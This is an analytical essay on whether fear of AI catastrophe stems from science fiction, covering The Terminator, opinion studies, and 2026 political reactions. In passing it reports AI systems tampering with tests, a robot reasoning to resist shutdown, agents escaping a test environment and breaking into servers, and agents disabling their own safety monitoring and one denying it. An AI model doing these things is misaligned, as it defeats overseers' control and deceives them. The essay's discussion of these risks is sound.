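This tracing can be misleading. Engineers often train a system by rewarding results, and it may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they meant. If they reward a program for passing tests, for example, it may learn to tamper with the tests. Humans assigned the goal in one sense, but they didn't want the program to tamper with the tests.

Even a goal that people did intend can lead a machine to resist them. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who also spoke at the October meeting, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent that, even without feelings, a soul or a wish to live.

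According to Catholic Culture, Russell told the meeting that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success would carry "a good chance that every human being will die". None of the Pope's five points was about superhuman machines or extinction. The first came closest. In it, Leo XIV said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also said that people must sometimes refuse to use AI. Those remarks would cover the machines Russell described, and a Catholic could apply them without accepting that any machine has a mind.

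The Vatican's emphasis on misuse may have causes besides its view of human nature. When the dicasteries wrote in January 2025, people were already using AI for fraud and in war, while machines that could escape human control were still largely a prediction. The Church also has a long tradition of teaching about war, labour and poverty, so its leaders have more to draw on when a danger comes from human greed or violence. Some secular critics of AI companies, who don't believe in souls, also put misuse first.

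## The Terminator and the charge that AI risk is science fiction

Many people who dismiss the danger from machines with goals of their own say that the idea comes from films, without mentioning souls or minds. They are usually thinking of James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), in which an American military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds robots to kill the survivors. It sends one robot back in time to kill the mother of the man who leads the human resistance. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and three billion people die in the war that follows.

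Cameron was probably not trying to make a forecast. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) repeats the legend that the idea for *The Terminator* came to him in a fever dream. But by 2024 he was saying that "the Skynet problem" was real.

### The standard picture of AI danger

Emilia Javorsky, a director at the Future of Life Institute, recalls in Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about the risks of AI, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She says people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a scheming machine, although real systems have no malevolence.

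The film has also helped people take the danger of machines that decide to kill seriously. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for the risk that machines might become able to choose to kill and carry it out before people had agreed on any rules.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest to find out how such images affect people's expectations. They interviewed half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. None of the students studied a technical subject. Asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*, including some who had never seen it. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

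Only two of the students thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most said that it exaggerates real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. People who accept a danger but expect it that far off have little reason to act on it now.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. They inferred this from the interviews and did not test it.

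One difference between the two sets of interviews concerns human specialness. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that AI would not produce genuine art for a long time, if ever. By 2024 and 2025, few assumed this, and some worried that AI was already doing artists' work. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator by then. The later interviews were with different students, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind, but the belief seems to have declined quickly once people could try the tools.

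### Two columns from September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that racing to develop AI was gambling with people's lives. Two American columnists brought up *The Terminator* in response.

In The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), Rich Lowry argues that people have seen how *The Terminator* ends, so they are unlikely to be foolish enough to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons. This assumes that an AI can get only what people give it, but two months earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

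Lowry has other arguments that do not depend on the film. He cannot see how a hostile AI would kill everyone, thinks people could unplug it, and expects China to cheat on any agreement to slow down. He also points out that ChatGPT gets basic sums and the New York Yankees' roster wrong, and concludes that it could not carry out anything as complicated as an apocalypse. He grants that companies have much more powerful models in their laboratories. He bases his low opinion of ChatGPT on its mistakes and says nothing about what makes humans special.

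The other column is R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), by Steven Greenhut, who opposes most regulation of AI. Despite the title, he finds the news alarming. He cites a British group's count of 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system, and compares the group's report to the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. He favors doing little mainly because he thinks legislators who can't modernize the Department of Motor Vehicles' computers will never control systems that baffle their own makers. He may be right about the legislators, but if nobody can control these systems, people have more reason to worry about them.

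### Why AI researchers ignored the danger

For years, most AI researchers also paid little attention to the risk of extinction, though they know the technology much better than columnists, who may know it mostly from films. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger tries to explain why. He recalls that he had heard the arguments before 2012 but assumed that other researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that their main reasons were cultural and historical.

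By 2012, Krueger writes, several waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower problems such as driverless cars. When people outside the field began to warn about extinction, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. He found that the researchers often did not know the arguments. The warnings were also easier to dismiss because no safe experiment can show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

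This is one man's impression of colleagues he disagrees with, so it has some of the weaknesses of any account of other people's motives. But he knew them and had once deferred to their judgment. Failed promises and distrust of outsiders are enough to explain the neglect he describes, and he does not mention a belief in human specialness.

An earlier statement supports him. In 2009 the AAAI, the scientific society behind the 2025 survey on scaling, asked a panel of experts to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's conclusion that it was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel reviewed earlier writing on the subject, but in its summary it grouped futurists with science-fiction authors. Yampolskiy also complains that anyone who has seen *The Terminator* feels qualified to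 join the debate, on either side.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner has a more sympathetic explanation of why people keep mentioning the film. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, he points out that human history has very few cases of a new technology threatening everyone. People judge an unfamiliar problem by the examples that come easily to mind, and here the vivid ones are fictional. He notes that experts do the same when they issue warnings.

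### What a story is worth as evidence

The existence of a film about murderous machines shows that somebody imagined them and thought that audiences would pay to watch. Whether this is evidence of a real danger depends on how likely such films would be in each case:

odds after learning of the film = odds before × (chance of such a film if the danger is real ÷ chance of such a film if it is not)

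Screenwriters would probably have written about murderous machines whether or not AI was dangerous, because such machines make good villains. The existence of these films therefore hardly changes the odds that AI is dangerous. A viewer who fears AI because of *The Terminator* and one who dismisses the risk because of it both make the mistake of treating the film as evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls this mistake generalizing from fictional evidence. He points out that a forecaster has to consider many possible futures and estimate how likely each is, while a novelist picks one and fills in the details. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. Someone could reasonably put the chance of a war against time-travelling robots at one in a billion and the chance of some disaster caused by AI at one in ten. But a person who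 starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Terminator*, and rightly answers no, may feel that they have also answered whether AI could cause a disaster at all.

Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat *The Terminator* like a case from history, even though they don't believe it. They treat its war as if it had happened on another planet and could happen on ours too.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, answer the charge of science fiction in an online supplement, *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?* Their main example is H. G. Wells, whose novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes countries fighting with atomic bombs. Wells's bombs burn for days instead of exploding all at once, but he was right that a bomb could run on nuclear energy. In 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin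 Roosevelt, urging him to try to build such a bomb before Germany did, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that he had instead read Wells and thrown the letter away as science fiction.

The example shows that a danger can be real even though a novelist thought of it first, but not that warnings about AI are correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that it does. Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invisible man, and a president would have been right to ignore a letter about either. Roosevelt had a better reason to act than the novel, because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the winter before.

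Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that people find superhuman AI strange because their intuitions come from a world in which only humans could do things like build a power plant and machines were always unintelligent tools. This view is close to a belief that humans differ in kind, but on their account people hold it because of what they have seen, as Turing thought, rather than because it flatters them. If so, it should fade as people see machines do more.

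### The case that the fear comes from fiction

Some critics think that people who warn about superintelligence have taken fiction too seriously. *Orga is not Mecha*, a paper subtitled "How Literal Readings of Fiction are Damaging the World", traces the claims of people in the AI industry to fiction. It calls their fear of autonomous machines a psychological displacement, arguing that they cannot face their responsibility for the environmental and social damage the industry does.

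Its main example is the director Stanley Kubrick. He consulted computer scientists for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. The film then influenced AI research. Kubrick returned to the subject in the 1980s with *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which he treated as a dark fairy tale about a company that claims it can turn machines ("mecha") into living beings ("orga").

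Even in this account, the influence ran in both directions, because Kubrick got some of his ideas from scientists. The idea of machines taking control is also much older than either film. When Turing predicted that this would happen, he mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and gave reasons that a reader could check. Someone who got the whole idea from a film could still be right.

Calling the fear displacement is a guess about an opponent's motives, as is the charge of wounded pride. It also cannot explain why people outside the industry, such as Stuart Russell, have the same fear.

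Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a more substantial case in 2023, in an essay for the magazine Noema. Three of them work at universities in Montreal and belong to or collaborate with Mila, an AI institute there, and Agüera y Arcas works at Google. They begin by calling extinction by superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline", but their argument is mostly about biology and economics:

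- One species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting it, or by changing its environment. AI is doing none of these to humans.
- AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent AI would have good reason to keep people alive.
- It could do without them only if mines, factories, shipping and power stations all ran themselves. Building all that would take a long time, and each stage would give people a chance to notice and intervene.

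They do not say that extinction by AI is impossible, only that it is too unlikely to be a global priority.

They also say that the people who fear AI are themselves guilty of human-centred thinking. The idea that a smarter species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one treats evolution as a contest for dominance, and they think this view may seem natural to people because humans are primates. But less intelligent species have wiped out smarter ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species.

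The plants are a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence decides which species survive. But they also show that one form of life can destroy others without hating or even noticing them, which is much closer to what Russell fears than Skynet is. The third step of the argument depends on people being willing to stop. A company that has automated its factories and is ahead of its rivals might see the warning and carry on, and so might a government.

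Richards and colleagues compare worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They are right that this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imaginable disaster. But the comparison works only if the danger from AI is very unlikely. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. A risk of that size would justify precautions without Pascal's reasoning, just as it would justify refusing to board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

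### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Finally, Richards and colleagues argue that talk of extinction takes limited attention away from surveillance, disinformation and job losses. Many critics made this argument in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates such risks, quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument that such narratives do distract, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines on one subject (catastrophe from AI, its present harms or its benefits), then rated various outcomes.

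The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen these headlines expected present harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

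So talk of extinction doesn't seem to distract the public, at least not straight away. Richards and colleagues were more worried about regulators, researchers and funders, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study those groups. A regulator with a small staff has to choose what to work on, whatever the public thinks.

In the experiments, headlines about extinction made people slightly more concerned. This is also some evidence against the idea that people dismiss warnings of extinction because they sound like a film. If most people reacted that way, the headlines should have had no effect or made them more dismissive.

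But slight concern may not lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to win public support for governing AI, write that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and do not see how the danger concerns them personally. All of these could affect someone who does not believe humans are special.

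### Killer robots in a survey

Governments have debated for years whether to ban autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". The campaigners' opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter explain how they tested this claim on 1,000 Americans. They compared answers about "killer robots" with answers about autonomous weapons. They also asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones. Half the sample answered these questions before the ones about weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards.

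Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no difference to people's opposition to them. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others. Asking about the films before asking about the weapons increased opposition only among the keenest fans. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

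Fans choose to watch science fiction, so another trait might explain their opposition to these weapons. But the order of the questions did not depend on what they had watched, so the films probably had some influence on them. Young and Carpenter conclude that everyone else's fear of the weapons comes mostly from the weapons themselves.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, although many had assumed they would.

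### A film that led to a security review

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. On 8 June, at a White House meeting about something else, he described the plot to officials and members of Congress, none of whom had seen it. He then asked, "Could something like this really happen?" (quoted in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*).

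General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would look into it. Kaplan (2016) reports that he came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a classified directive on the security of the government's computers.

Reagan took a question from the film, rather than evidence, and put it to someone who could find the answer. Lowry also began with a film, but he took its ending as a reason to think that the danger was unlikely. Reagan's question was easier than one about superhuman AI, though, because experts could examine the government's existing computers. Vessey could not have checked in a week how a machine that nobody had built would behave.

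### Humanlike villains and human victories

*The Terminator* could mislead viewers about the danger from AI. Skynet regards humans as enemies, so viewers might think a machine has to hate people to harm them. Its soldiers look like people or metal skeletons, so viewers might expect to see the danger coming. The human resistance is also winning, which is why Skynet resorts to time travel. John W. Campbell preferred stories in which humans beat their rivals, and film studios have commercial reasons to prefer them too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning or a fight, would be less fun to watch, even though it may be more likely to happen.

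These studies do not show whether viewers learn these lessons. Young and Carpenter counted the films that people had seen but did not compare films in which humans win with films in which they lose. Vicsek and Pinter's students described machine uprisings and dictatorships, and one imagined a civil war that left people living in smaller societies, but the interviewers did not ask who they thought would win. Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines rather than stories with heroes. To test the effect of human victories, researchers would have to assign people at random to films with different endings and ask them some weeks later how likely humanity is to survive.

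More is known about humanlike villains. Pauketat and colleagues found that a machine that acts on its own can worry people even if it feels nothing, so it doesn't have to resemble Skynet to be worrying. A few of the Hungarian students became more positive about AI because they found the films' portrayal of it so one-sided.

### The "hoax" of 2026

People soon called 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day" because of that month's break-in at Hugging Face, though it involved no robots or weapons. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI. He thought that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for more caution.

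Two days later President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax in a series of social media posts. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he mocked the ideas that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei's essay was about software that breaks into computers, so Trump was rejecting the danger shown in films instead of the one Amodei described. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

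Trump's stated reasons were political and economic. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports his claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He also asked why an industry's leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Share prices had slipped that morning at the prospect of slower expansion, and data centres had become an issue in the November elections. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) adds that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

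None of this depends on a belief that humans are special. Trump grouped the warnings about AI with the investigation into his links with Russia and the "Global Warming Scam", neither of which threatens the idea that humans are unique. He may also believe that humanity will survive whatever happens, but he did not give that as a reason. Some who took the danger seriously used more human-centred language than he did. On the day of his posts, Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct", which said that models should remain "subordinate to humanity".

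Trump abruptly ended a press session in late September when a reporter began to challenge his claim, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI Question*.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was publishing evidence of misbehaviour by its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put the total at 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. A few days later OpenAI described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

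These cases do not show that AI will kill everyone, and a company that looks for misbehaviour will find more of it. But readers could check the evidence whatever they thought of *The Terminator*, and the cases made it harder to claim that the whole problem was made up.

By November Trump had changed his tone. Early that month, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

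The published cases, the elections or his talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, may have persuaded him, but his public remarks don't show which. In two months he went from calling the danger a hoax to saying that it needed careful management. Throughout, he opposed strong regulation and worried about China, and these two views explain what he said in both months better than any belief about human nature does.
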